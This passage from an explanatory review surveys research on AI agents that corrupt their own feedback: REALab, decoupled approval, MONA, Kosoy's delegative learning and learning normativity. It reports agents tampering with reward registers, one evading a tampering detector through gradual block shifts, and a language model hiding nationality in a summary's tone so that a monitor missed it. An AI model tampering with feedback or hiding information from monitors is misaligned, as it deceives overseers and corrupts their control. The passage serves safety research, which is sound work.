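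Learning from stories, in which an agent infers values from news reports, novels and fairy tales, can meet the condition because many states can provide feedback about the same state. A story can describe any state, and the agent can hear it almost anywhere. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a human occasionally carefully evaluates a situation, can meet the condition because the agent can receive the evaluation in a safe state, such as the laboratory, where engineers have checked the equipment. The paper judges these two methods the safest and recommends combining several sources, as people do when they learn from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents.

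Some researchers had argued informally that an inverse reinforcement learning agent is immune to corruption because it uses its data only as evidence about what the human wants, and so gains nothing by spoiling that evidence. Everitt and colleagues give a counterexample with two states. Whenever the agent lets the human influence the next move from state 2, it perceives her choosing to stay, and half the time they stay. This could mean that she wants to stay and succeeds half the time, or that she wants to leave and succeeds half the time, but the agent misperceives her choice because state 2 is corrupt. State 1 provides no evidence either way. An agent that considers corruption unlikely stays in state 2 permanently, and if she wanted to leave, it has the highest possible regret. They concede that this example is more contrived than those needed to fool an agent that learns from ordinary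 reward.

Stories may be ranked too high. The majority vote is taken across the places where the agent receives reports, so it works if the faults are in those places, but not if the fault is in the story itself, because the agent will then hear the same mistake everywhere. The paper acknowledges that stories and human evaluations may contain systematic errors, and says that these probably need different assumptions. If every state gives the same false reports, the No Free Lunch theorem applies again, because the agent can't distinguish consistent corruption from none.

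The laboratory has a similar weakness. Even if its equipment is perfect, the human still needs to know what room B is like. If she relies on the robot's recording, a camera fault in that room will affect her evaluation too. The theorem also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, and Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if that information is also corrupt.

### A model in which the agent asks questions

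Kumar and colleagues developed a more flexible model, the Corrupt Feedback MDP, in which the agent can choose what to ask about. It keeps the states, actions and true reward of an ordinary MDP. At each step *t*, the following happens:

1. In state *S*ₜ, the agent takes an action and submits a query *K*ₜ.
2. The feedback provider answers with δ(*S*ₜ, *K*ₜ). This answer could be a reward, a demonstration or an opinion about some action.
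3. The action changes the state to *S*ₜ₊₁.
4. The agent receives c(*S*ₜ₊₁, *K*ₜ, δ(*S*ₜ, *K*ₜ)), where c is the corruption function.

Corruption depends on the state after the action, so an action can corrupt the feedback about itself. The agent's designer chooses the feedback function δ, but the environment determines the corruption function c. A designer who doesn't trust rewards can therefore ask for a different kind of feedback, but can't change c.

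REALab, their simulation platform, implements this model in a simulated physical world. Agents move through three-dimensional rooms collecting apples. All feedback, including reward, reaches the agent through "registers", which are objects in the room, rather than through a separate channel. The main kind of register has two blocks, a base and an offset block, and its value is the distance between them along one axis. To send a reward of 1, the feedback provider puts the offset block one unit from the base's original position.

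If the agent pushes the offset block five units further away, the reading is 6 instead of 1, but the next reward moves the block back to its correct position. If the agent instead pushes the base five units in the opposite direction, the reading is also 6, and every later reading is 5 too high. The simulated physics of pushing blocks determines which actions count as corruption, so Kumar and colleagues didn't have to write a rule for it.

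REALab is still an easy test in some respects. Agents can collect apples without touching a register, and the designers sometimes had to move the registers closer before the agents discovered tampering. An agent with a human supervisor would often have to interact with the feedback channel to do its job. Kumar and colleagues treat failure in REALab as a strong warning, but they take only limited reassurance from success.

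### Rating one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, use this freedom to ask questions. Their agents learn from approval, a rating that a supervisor gives an action after considering its long-term consequences. The agent therefore only needs to choose the action with the highest expected approval now, without planning for later ratings. The idea of directing agents by approval comes from Paul Christiano.

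Approval alone doesn't stop an agent from tampering, because an action can still inflate its own rating. One remedy would be to have the supervisor rate each action before the agent takes it, but then the agent would have to wait for a human at every step. Decoupled approval avoids the wait:

1. The agent draws an action *a* to take and, independently, an action *k* to ask about. It uses the same policy for both draws, so they sometimes coincide.
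2. It takes *a*, which may interfere with the feedback channel.
3. It receives the supervisor's rating of *k*, including any corruption that *a* caused.
4. It uses this rating to make *k* more or less likely in future.

Suppose the robot can either clean, which deserves a rating of 1, or lean on a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating arrives at that step. It currently does each half the time.

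| | Rating the action taken | Rating an independent query |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of cleaning | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |
| Average rating of leaning on the button | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

With ordinary approval, the robot learns to lean on the button. With decoupled approval, the robot is equally likely to be leaning on the button whichever action it asks about, so the button raises the average approval for both actions by the same amount and cleaning keeps its lead of 1. Even if the robot leaned on the button 90% of the time, cleaning would average 10 and leaning 9.

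The proof covers what the paper calls additive, query-independent corruption, which has the form

c(*s*, *k*, *d*) = *d* + *c*_*s*,

where *d* is the true rating and *c*_*s* is an amount that depends on the state the agent has reached but not on its question. For a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update is the same as it would be without corruption. Adding the same expected amount to every action's rating has no average effect, since the probabilities must still add up to one.

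But individual updates are much noisier. In the example, the button adds either 0 or 10, so a single rating is typically 5 away from the average for that action. If the robot kept leaning on the button half the time, it would need about 200 ratings of each action to reduce the typical error in the difference between the averages to 0.5, half of cleaning's true lead.

The proof doesn't apply to the cloth that makes every reading 1.0, because the cloth replaces the rating instead of adding to it, but the same reasoning still helps. If cleaning deserves a rating of 0.8, covering the sensor deserves 0, and the robot covers it half the time, then cleaning gets an average rating of 0.9 and covering gets 0.5. The gap is 0.4 instead of 0.8, so the robot learns more slowly, but it still learns to prefer cleaning.

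### When independent draws are still correlated

Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, needs an extra correction. The agent draws its action and its query independently at each step, but it draws both from a policy that changes over time. When the policy favours the button, the robot presses it and asks about it more often. Over the whole run, questions about the button therefore tend to coincide with inflated ratings, even though asking doesn't affect the rating.

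Uesato and colleagues fix this by giving more weight to answers about actions the agent rarely asks about. They prove that the estimated differences between actions then converge to the true ones. In simulations of a problem with the same numbers as the button example, the corrected method preferred the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs. The uncorrected method did so in 15 runs, and ordinary approval did so in none.

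### Results in simulation

The main experiment uses a REALab task in which each small apple is worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback received ever differed by more than 10 from the feedback sent.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
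|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained directly on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent trained on the true reward had nothing to gain by moving the registers, so its 6% is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that figure.

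Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from approval. An agent that optimizes only its next rating won't cross a room to reach a register, though it will pick one up if its route to an apple passes close by. Decoupling removed much of this remaining tampering. Its effect on the return is less clear for the policy-gradient agents. Their returns of 13.4 and 13.7 are too close to distinguish given the variation between training runs, and each averages only two runs.

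The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on a separate agent that hadn't trained against it. But the agent that had trained against it learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval doesn't depend on recognising tampering, and the supervisor in this experiment didn't try to penalise it.

In a second REALab task, the supervisor did disapprove of tampering. All the approval agents tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, compared with 68% for standard reinforcement learning. Decoupling made a larger difference in 1,000 small, randomly generated problems where corruption was larger than the real rewards. The decoupled policy-gradient agent earned at least 80% of the supervisor's own return in every problem, while the ordinary approval agent did so in 35% of them.

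The supervisor in all these tests was a program that had already learned the task from uncorrupted rewards. The experiments therefore show that decoupling can protect good ratings on their way to the agent. They did not test whether people could supply ratings that good.

### Corruption that depends on the question

The proof fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the ratings users give when asked about those same actions. Suppose a personal assistant can either do something useful, which deserves a rating of 1, or recommend an addictive game, which deserves 0. A user who has just played the game rates game recommendations 10 points too high and everything else correctly. If the assistant recommends the game with probability *p*, the average rating for recommending it is 10*p*, compared with 1 for being useful.

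An assistant that starts out recommending the game 50% of the time gets an average rating of 5 for it and learns to recommend it more, while one that starts at 5% gets an average of 0.5 and learns to recommend it less. The threshold is 10%. Ordinary approval has no such threshold, because every recommendation of the game gets a rating of 10. This supports Uesato and colleagues' unproven suggestion that decoupling could still work outside their assumption if the agent seldom chooses self-aggrandising actions.

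But the calculation assumes that the effect on the user lasts for one step. If it lasts for 20, the user will be affected about 18% of the time, even if the assistant recommends the game on only 1% of steps. The average rating for recommending the game is then 1.8, so the assistant learns to do it more. If the effect is permanent, one recommendation is enough to cause this. Decoupled approval therefore offers little protection against lasting changes to what people want, which are among the main reasons to worry about tampering with human feedback.

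Results from REALab provide little evidence about this case, because the two-block registers can't permanently raise the feedback for particular actions. Uesato and colleagues note that their assumption doesn't strictly hold in REALab either, so the results still go somewhat beyond the proof.

Decoupling also can't correct a supervisor's own mistakes. If she believes that leaning on the button is useful, the robot will receive her mistaken rating whether or not it is leaning on the button. The proofs assume that she knows the environment well enough that the action she rates highest is the best one in the long run.

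A person finds it harder to rate actions that the agent didn't take. With ordinary approval she can watch what happens before she answers, but with decoupled approval she usually has to imagine it. Decoupling need not increase the number of ratings per step, though the agent may need more steps because of the extra noise. The REALab agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, and a person rating one action a second would need more than three years without a break to rate that many. Uesato and colleagues weren't trying to reduce the amount of feedback, and they point to other approval methods, which did not use decoupling, that learned simple video games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

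### Later work on approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed a related method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". As in decoupled approval, the agent maximises only its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. But the overseer rates the action the agent takes, and must make the forecast without using that action's observed consequences.

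One of their experiments shows why the last condition matters. A language model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its summary, and a monitor failed to notice. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this.

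Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the overseer's forecast with the result of having a frozen model make the loan decision, an approach they describe as "conceptually related to decoupled approval". The agent couldn't coordinate with its own later decisions, but it still learned to encode the nationality in the tone of the summary, and the frozen model responded to it. This shows that separating the rating from the agent's own future behaviour isn't enough if the rating still depends on outcomes that the agent can exploit. The experiment didn't test decoupled approval itself, because the agent didn't request feedback on an independently drawn action.

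MONA and decoupled approval protect against different problems. MONA removes the benefit of preparing a deception that would be rewarded several steps later, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can still gain by manipulating its current rating. Decoupling would remove that gain if the manipulation raised all ratings equally, as the button does. Neither method helps if the proposed action looks better to the overseer than it is.

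Both methods also need someone to provide good approval. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced MONA's ideal overseer with trained classifiers in a small grid where an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice. In the original results, ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the camera in 91.5% of episodes, while MONA with ideal approval never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath's best agent with a learned overseer also never exploited the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, mostly because it failed to do the task. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so too little training may explain the poor result as much as the learned overseer does.

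## Can an adviser keep the agent out of states where feedback fails?

Decoupled approval gives little protection against actions that permanently change the supervisor, so the agent has to avoid these actions from the start and can't find out which they are by trying them. Vanessa Kosoy (2017) suggested in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* that the agent could learn which actions to avoid from an adviser who takes over some of its decisions.

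### Handing over a decision

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can take an ordinary action or delegate to the adviser at each step. If it delegates, the adviser picks an ordinary action for that step, with the same effect as if the agent had taken it. The agent sees which action she picked and the resulting state. It also receives a reward at every step.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) presents a method for handling traps in general, with corruption as one application. It starts from a choice between heaven and hell, like Leike and Hutter's, which no agent can safely make alone. An agent with an adviser who never enters the trap can delegate the choice to her once and then copy her.

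Kosoy calls an adviser "ε-sane" if she meets two conditions in every state:

- She never takes an action that reduces what the agent can earn in the long run. She may waste time, but she doesn't enter traps.
- She takes a best long-term action with a probability greater than ε.

An adviser can meet these conditions and still be bad at the task. In a bandit problem, where no choice has lasting effects, an adviser who chooses at random is sane if ε is small enough. An agent that always delegated to her would do no better than chance, so it has to learn from her which actions are safe and then find the best of them itself.

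The algorithm holds *N* hypotheses. Each one describes both the environment and how the adviser behaves in it. The agent starts by giving them equal probability and then proceeds as follows:

1. Every *T* steps, it draws a new hypothesis by Thompson sampling and adopts the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis it still holds. If so, it takes the action itself. If not, it delegates.
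3. It updates its beliefs on everything it sees, including the adviser's choices, and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

If the agent's hypotheses relate different rooms to one another, the adviser's behaviour in a few rooms can show that an action is safe in the others, even if the agent has never seen her take it there.

### What the regret bound depends on

Kosoy measures regret as a share of the most the agent could conceivably earn, so it lies between 0 and 1. With suitable choices of *T* and η, and a long enough horizon, the regret under any of the hypotheses is at most

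C × [*N*⁶ ln *N* × (1/ε + |A|) × (t̄ + 1) × (1 − γ)]^(1/4).

- C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.
- *N* is the number of hypotheses, one of which must be true.
- ε is the lower limit on how often the adviser picks a best action.
- |A| is the number of ordinary actions.
- t̄ is roughly the total reward that a recoverable mistake can cost, averaged over the hypotheses. In a building where the robot can change rooms freely, it is at most 1.
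- γ is the discount factor, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans.

The regret shrinks slowly towards zero as the horizon grows. Halving the bound takes a horizon 16 times as long. The number of hypotheses matters even more. Suppose there are three actions, ε is 0.1, t̄ is 1, and C happens to be 1. With two hypotheses, the bound drops below 1, and so becomes informative, at a horizon of about 1,150 steps, but with ten hypotheses this takes about 60 million steps.

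The agent rarely needs the adviser. The number of delegations grows only with the fourth root of the horizon, so a horizon 16 times as long requires about twice as many. However, the designers must fix the horizon in advance, because the right values of *T* and η depend on it.

### Treating corrupt states as traps

All of this assumes accurate rewards. In her 2017 post, Kosoy extends it to environments with corrupt states, where the reward can be wrong and the adviser can behave in any way at all. The agent starts in an uncorrupt state, and the adviser must be sane in every uncorrupt state. There are three further conditions:

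- From an uncorrupt state, no action that the adviser might take has any chance of leading to a corrupt one.
- The agent can do almost as well as possible without ever entering a corrupt state.
- If two hypotheses both treat a situation as uncorrupt, they agree about its reward.

The agent then replaces all the corrupt states in each hypothesis with a single state that gives a reward of 0 and has no exit. It runs the ordinary algorithm on the edited hypotheses.

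Suppose the robot starts at a charging station and at each step can move to the station, room A or room B. It has the same two hypotheses, which no sensor reading could tell apart. Either room B is good, or its sensor is faulty.

| | Charging station | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| True reward if room B is good | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| True reward if room B's sensor is faulty | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
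| Reward after editing the faulty-sensor hypothesis | 0 | 0.8 | 0 forever |

Under the edited hypothesis, the robot can't leave room B. This is false, but harmless as long as the robot stays out. The edit also replaces a disagreement about rewards with one about where the door to room B leads, which is a room worth 1.0 under one hypothesis and a dead end under the other. The original algorithm can handle that because it was designed for traps.

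Suppose the adviser always goes to room A if the sensor is faulty, but goes to room A 80% of the time and room B 20% of the time if room B is good. When the robot draws the faulty-sensor hypothesis, it wants to go to room A, and it goes because the adviser might do the same under either hypothesis. When it draws the hypothesis that room B is good, it wants to go to room B, but it delegates because the adviser would never go there if the sensor were faulty.

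If she picks room B, the robot rules out the faulty-sensor hypothesis and can stay in room B from then on. Each time she picks room A, the odds that the sensor is faulty rise by a factor of 1.25. With η at 5%, the robot rejects the hypothesis that room B is good after she has picked room A 14 times in a row, and it then stays in room A. If room B is actually good, this happens with 4% probability, and the robot then loses 0.2 per step.

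The adviser's choices are a form of decoupled feedback, because the robot can learn about room B from them while it is somewhere else. They can therefore settle what the readings couldn't.

The proof has three parts. First, the adviser never enters the changed part of the edited environment, so she is sane there and the earlier theorem applies. Second, by the second condition, the best achievable reward is almost the same in both environments. Third, the agent can't do worse in the real environment than in the edited one, because no true reward is below 0. Together, these limit regret in true reward, and the limit shrinks at the same rate as before.

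The second condition excludes some ordinary cases. If room B were worth 1.0 but its broken sensor read 0.1, the best policy would be to go in and ignore the sensor. The robot would stay out, and the theorem wouldn't bound the resulting loss.

### What the adviser now has to get right

The agent no longer has to assume that its rewards are accurate everywhere, or use the readings to work out where they are wrong. It still relies on accurate rewards in the uncorrupt states. The rest of the uncorrupted-feedback assumption now applies to the adviser. The agent concludes that an action is safe if she might take it, so there must be no chance of her taking an unsafe one.

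An adviser's mistakes about safety are serious because the agent amplifies them. Suppose the sensor in room B is faulty, but the adviser also trusts its reading of 1.0 and goes there on 20% of her turns. She loses 0.12 a step on average. The robot concludes from her first visit that room B is good, stays there permanently and loses 0.6 a step. An adviser who went there once in a thousand turns would eventually have the same effect if the robot were still delegating. Once inside, the robot has no other safeguard. Under the edited hypothesis, the door leads to a dead end with a reward of 0, so an ordinary reading of 1.0 counts as further evidence that the room is good.

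A perfect adviser doesn't make the agent perfectly safe either. Suppose that when the sensor is faulty she goes to room A half the time and back to the charging station the other half. There is a chance of just under 1% that she picks room A on each of the first seven delegations, in which case the robot would drop the true hypothesis and move into the faulty room. A longer horizon calls for a lower threshold, which makes such accidents rarer, but the theorem doesn't rule them out. MIRI's *New paper* (2019), an announcement of the work, goes further, claiming that under certain assumptions the agent will "never" have its reward or advice channel tampered with.

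### The inverse version

Kosoy had already allowed for corruption in an earlier model from 2017, delegative inverse reinforcement learning. In this version only the adviser can see the reward, which makes it a special case of an assistance game. The agent has to learn both what is safe and what is valuable from her choices, so it needs a better adviser. If an action loses a share *L* of all future value, then

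P(action) ≤ exp(−β*L*) × P(her most likely action),

where β measures how rational she is. For the guarantee to hold, β has to grow faster than the two-thirds power of the horizon.

This still allows small mistakes. With a horizon of a million steps and a β of 10,000, wasting one step loses about a millionth of the total value, so she can do that almost as often as she picks her favourite action. An action that loses 1% of all future value has to be at least e^100 times less likely than her favourite, so in practice she never takes it.

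Corruption here is an irreversible event, such as someone sabotaging the channel between adviser and agent, manipulating the adviser or taking her place. Afterwards, she may behave in any way at all. The agent must be able to avoid the event for a long time without giving up much value. The adviser must be so averse to it that she acts as if the agent would do the worst possible thing forever once she was corrupted.

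Kosoy considered this much too strong, since by then the agent might have learned enough to notice the corruption and continue without the adviser. In a simpler revised version, the adviser can still behave arbitrarily in corrupt states, provided that every way into them requires an action she would never take. The revised version can also represent partial corruption, which the later model with visible rewards can't, because each state in that model is either corrupt or not.

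### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted in an online exchange with Kosoy that this was much progress. If the agent stays out of trouble only because the adviser never goes anywhere that reward hacking could occur, its safety seems to come entirely from the adviser.

Kosoy replied that staying away is the right behaviour. She gave the example of a state in which something has scrambled a person's brain so that the person gives high rewards, and Shah agreed that an agent shouldn't explore it. Kosoy also argued that an agent that hacks its own reward can be seen as ignorant of the true model of corruption, and that the adviser's choices supply the missing information.

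The theorem's condition is slightly weaker than Shah's objection suggests. The adviser can work next to a faulty room, as long as nothing she does could take her into it. But even a tiny chance of entering a faulty state violates the condition, so no adviser would meet it if the sensor in every room had a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step. Kosoy calls the requirement "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", and in the exchange she accepted that the model was extremely simplified.

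Her later work on preventing catastrophes relaxes it. The uncorrupt states are divided into dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is pending, and safe ones. In a dangerous state, each step may go wrong with a small probability δ, and this includes entering a corrupt state. In a safe state, the strict conditions still apply. If the agent needs τ steps on average to reach safety, its regret in the typical case is of the order of

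δ × τ^(1/4) / (1 − γ)^(3/4).

With a horizon of 100 million steps and a τ of 16, this is two million times δ, ignoring constants. The chance of an error at each step therefore has to be well below one in two million. Within such limits, the agent can do much better than its adviser. As MIRI points out, it can prevent catastrophes that she couldn't have prevented alone.

Shah then restated the objection by asking whether this would give any safety beyond having a person review everything the AI does, or would only reduce the work of reviewing. Kosoy said the current version more or less just reduced the work. That still seems useful, since nobody can review every action of a fast system, but it means the agent is no safer than its reviewer.

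Shah and Kosoy didn't settle whether an agent would start with the right hypotheses. Shah saw this as the main difficulty, and expected a real system's implicit prior to contain many more hypotheses that lead to capable behaviour than ones that lead to safe and capable behaviour. Kosoy answered that any system powerful enough to matter must already have sophisticated models of people, so modelling the adviser as well shouldn't be much harder. This reply addresses whether the system could represent the adviser, but it is less convincing on whether training would produce a system that uses that model to decide when to defer.

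### How would the adviser know what is safe?

Another commenter asked why anyone should expect such an adviser to exist, since she would need to understand a great deal about what the AI was doing. One of Kosoy's results for the inverse version partly answers this by showing that the adviser doesn't have to know the true environment. If she has only beliefs about it, and the agent's prior treats those beliefs as well calibrated, the agent ends up doing as well as possible according to her beliefs. Kosoy regards this as arguably the best one can expect, but the agent does inherit her errors. An adviser who is wrongly 90% sure that room B is good would work there herself, and the robot would learn to do the same.

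A harder problem is that the agent changes the situations in which the adviser has to choose. She may act sensibly alone, but not when she takes over halfway through a plan she didn't make. The commenter's example was an AI that is building a nuclear reactor and hands a decision to someone who doesn't understand reactors. In Shah's similar example, the adviser doesn't realise that a complicated gadget is a self-replicating robot.

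Kosoy answers that the adviser should keep a diary of her reasoning, which counts as part of the environment. The adviser wouldn't start on a reactor without first writing down how it works and why it is a good idea. An agent that takes only the actions she might take therefore can't start on one until it has written the kind of explanation she could have written. The commenter thought this was just transparency. Kosoy agreed that one could call it that, but said it would follow here from the agent's ordinary caution, without a separate technique for transparency.

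Kosoy proposed the diary without a formal analysis, and she acknowledged a gap in it. The agent could record all the arguments the adviser might have thought of in favor of a plan and none of those against it. The adviser could have written each entry, but the diary as a whole would be misleading. Kosoy hoped to close the gap with ideas from debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.

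## Can an agent learn how far to trust its feedback?

Kosoy's delegating agent relies completely on its adviser for safety, because its designers assume that she never takes an unsafe action. An agent could instead try to estimate how reliable its feedback is.

### Uncertain evidence

Ordinary Bayesian updating treats evidence as certain once it arrives. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that falls short of certainty. If an observation leaves an agent with probability *q* that *E* is true, its new probability for a hypothesis *H* is

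P_new(*H*) = *q* × P(*H* | *E*) + (1 − *q*) × P(*H* | not *E*).

Suppose a robot has done something that is equally likely to be good or bad, and an evaluator who is right 80% of the time holds up a card with her verdict. The light is poor, and the robot is only 70% sure that the card reads "good". A clear "good" would raise its belief that the action was good to 0.8, and a clear "bad" would lower it to 0.2. Weighting these by the probability of each reading gives a new belief of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

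Jeffrey's rule takes the 70% as given. That figure is the robot's confidence about the card after looking, which also reflects anything it believed beforehand, so it doesn't measure how informative the glimpse was. If a second glimpse leaves the robot 60% sure, the rule gives 0.56, and the first glimpse no longer affects the result.

The rule also covers only doubt about what the card says. The robot may read the card perfectly and still doubt that the verdict is honest, and it can represent that doubt only if its hypotheses include whether the feedback channel is corrupted.

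### A channel that someone may have captured

Now the light is good, but there is a 30% chance that someone has captured the channel and makes it say "good" every time. After *k* ratings of "good" in a row, the robot compares two likelihoods:

- If the action is good, the probability of those ratings is 0.7 × 0.8^*k* + 0.3.
- If the action is bad, it is 0.7 × 0.2^*k* + 0.3.

| "Good" ratings in a row | Belief that the action is good | Belief that the channel is captured |
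|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

The praise helps at first, but an honest evaluator who is wrong a fifth of the time would rarely say "good" ten times in a row, even about a good action. So the robot concludes that the channel is probably captured and goes back to knowing almost nothing about the action. A robot that trusted the channel completely would by then put the odds that the action is good at a million to one.

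If one of the ten ratings had been "bad", the robot could have ruled out capture, because a captured channel never produces a "bad" rating. The other nine ratings would then count in full, and the odds that the action is good would be about 65,000 to 1.

This also shows how much the robot's conclusions depend on its assumptions about capture. Someone who controls the channel and knows those assumptions can make the robot almost certain that a bad action is good by sending nine ratings of "good" and one of "bad". The robot also has to know that capture lasts from one rating to the next. If it thought that each rating had a separate 30% chance of being captured, ten ratings of "good" would raise the odds that the action is good to about 800 to 1.

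Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, derive this kind of reasoning from axioms about rational preference. Suppose someone tells an agent that signal *s* has probability σ(*s* | ω) when the state of the world is ω. An agent that doesn't fully trust this description updates as if the probability were

τσ(*s* | ω) + (1 − τ)ρ(*s* | ω),

where τ is its degree of trust and ρ describes the signals it would expect otherwise. For the robot's first rating, τ is 0.7 and ρ gives "good" a probability of 1.

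For Noor and Yang, complete trust amounts to a property they call homogeneity, which means that scaling down all of a signal's likelihoods by the same factor doesn't change what the agent concludes from it. They prove that an agent that satisfies their other axioms for Bayesian updating must behave as if it used some mixture of this form. (The theorem requires at least four possible states, so the robot's two-state problem only illustrates it.)

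When an agent doesn't fully trust its feedback, the rarity of a signal matters. One example is an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money, which is so unlikely that it suggests a scam. Suppose the evaluator also has a card that reads "superb", which she uses for 8% of good actions and 2% of bad ones. That four-to-one ratio is the same as for the "good" card, so a trusting robot would raise its belief that the action was good to 0.8 after either card. If a captured channel would always send "superb", the suspicious robot raises its belief only to 0.53 after seeing that card.

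Noor and Yang cite an experiment in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they didn't fully trust the description of their information. But τ and ρ are subjective in their theorem, so an agent can satisfy every axiom and still be badly mistaken about its source.

### Where do the 80% and the 30% come from?

The robot may be unable to learn the evaluator's accuracy from her ratings alone. Suppose she is either right 80% of the time or wrong 80% of the time, with equal probability, and each action is equally likely to be good or bad. However many actions she rates, the robot can't tell which kind of evaluator she is, because the other kind would be just as likely to give the same ratings if the good and bad actions were swapped. The same mirror-image problem arises in the No Free Lunch theorem.

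A firmer opinion about the actions breaks the tie, but the robot then judges the evaluator by whether she agrees with it. If it is 90% sure that an action is bad and she rates the action "good", its confidence that she is accurate drops from 50% to 26%, and its opinion of the action doesn't change. The robot trusts her less even if her rating was correct.

von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn distinguish such belief-based models of trust from outcome-based ones, in which an agent learns who was right from what happens. They discuss an influential belief-based model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, which allows for sources that are reliably wrong, and describe some recent results for it as "disastrous". Their own simulations put agents that communicate and update their trust in a somewhat better light. Noor and Yang also find that incomplete trust produces a form of confirmation bias, although their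 agent follows Bayes' rule throughout.

Outcomes are better evidence when the robot can get them. An inspector could look at the floor and report whether the evaluator was right. But the inspector makes errors too, and someone may also control what the inspector reports. The robot must either assume a figure for the inspector's reliability or learn it from another source, whose reliability it must also assume or learn.

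### Learning without a gold standard

Demski addressed this regress in a 2020 proposal called learning normativity. By "normativity" he means correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should", and his main example is language. Children learn English from people who make mistakes and from rules that have exceptions. Neither the rules nor the speech defines correct English, yet nearly every child learns it, and some end up using it better than their teachers.

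Machine learning usually copes with a missing definition by adopting a gold standard, a proxy that researchers treat as the truth for their purposes. If the proxy is flawed, designers can have the system learn a better one, but they then need a standard for that learning. Demski thinks each such step gains something and leaves a new problem of the same kind. He wants one learner that accepts feedback about every level of its own learning and treats none of it as final. This calls for some unusual kinds of feedback:

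- Uncertain feedback lets an evaluator say that an action was probably good.
- Reinterpretable feedback lets the system change its mind about what an earlier rating meant. If it discovers that the evaluator mixed up rooms A and B for a week, it can swap that week's ratings instead of discarding them.
- Process-level feedback lets her object to a line of reasoning, such as "covering the camera will get me a high rating", without first showing that it led to a bad result.
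- Whole-process feedback extends this to every part of the system, including the part that handles her objections.

Demski proposes process-level feedback as a remedy for the reward-seeking hypothesis, which no reward can rule out. In a Bayesian system, the evaluator could set that hypothesis's probability to zero, but the system would then become more confident in other variants of reward-seeking, even if she meant to reject that whole way of thinking. Suppose the system has four hypotheses with a probability of 25% each, and two of them are variants of reward-seeking. If she sets one variant to zero, the other rises to 33%, because the remaining three must add up to 100%. The same happens with Solomonoff's list, even when two programs share most of their code.

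A second set of hypotheses, about which of the first set are harmful, would let the system generalise from her objection. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski rejects this design because nobody could then correct the second set, which is just as likely to contain harmful members. He would rather have hypotheses judge one another and themselves, but admits it is unclear how such a system would update. How much the system endorsed a hypothesis could depend on how much it already endorsed it. Each observation would shift the hypotheses' probabilities directly, and then shift them again because the hypotheses doing the judging had gained or lost influence, which looks incompatible with Bayes' rule.

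Demski sketched one construction using quantilisers. His version of a quantiliser needs a value function to score possible outputs, a distribution of outputs that are probably safe, and a fraction, such as the best tenth, from which it picks at random. Other quantilisers produce all of these inputs, still others produce theirs, and so on without end. To avoid this regress, Demski looks for a mixture of candidates that reproduces itself, meaning that if the system draws its inputs from the mixture and runs the quantiliser, the results have the same distribution as the mixture. Feedback about any level is then evidence about which mixture to use.

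He points out two serious flaws. The rule for translating a person's feedback into an update is permanently fixed, so the system can't reinterpret feedback, although enabling it to do so was one of the aims. Harmful candidates in the starting mixture could also choose innocent-looking successors with subtle bugs and then disappear, leaving nothing for the evaluator to object to.

### How much of this does a learner need?

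Rohin Shah, who also questioned Kosoy's model, doubts that people could supply such feedback. They would have to judge reasoning about reasoning at arbitrarily high levels, and people who think that abstractly often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. He also worries that the idealised algorithm takes all its feedback at the start, because he thinks people need to give feedback as they see what the system does.

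Shah also thinks the requirements are stronger than necessary. A system with a reasonable grasp of what it means to be helpful would probably do well enough without being right at every level. He suspects that simply treating feedback as uncertain helps a lot, and that this explains why Boltzmann rationality has succeeded as a model of human choice.

The example of the captured channel partly supports him. The robot's figure of 30% doesn't have to be accurate, because any figure from 10% to 50% leaves its belief between 0.53 and 0.66 after ten ratings of "good", while a robot that never considers capture becomes falsely certain. But a robot whose uncertainty has a fixed form isn't protected from someone who slips in one "bad" rating. To be protected from that, it has to be able to revise its idea of what capture looks like.

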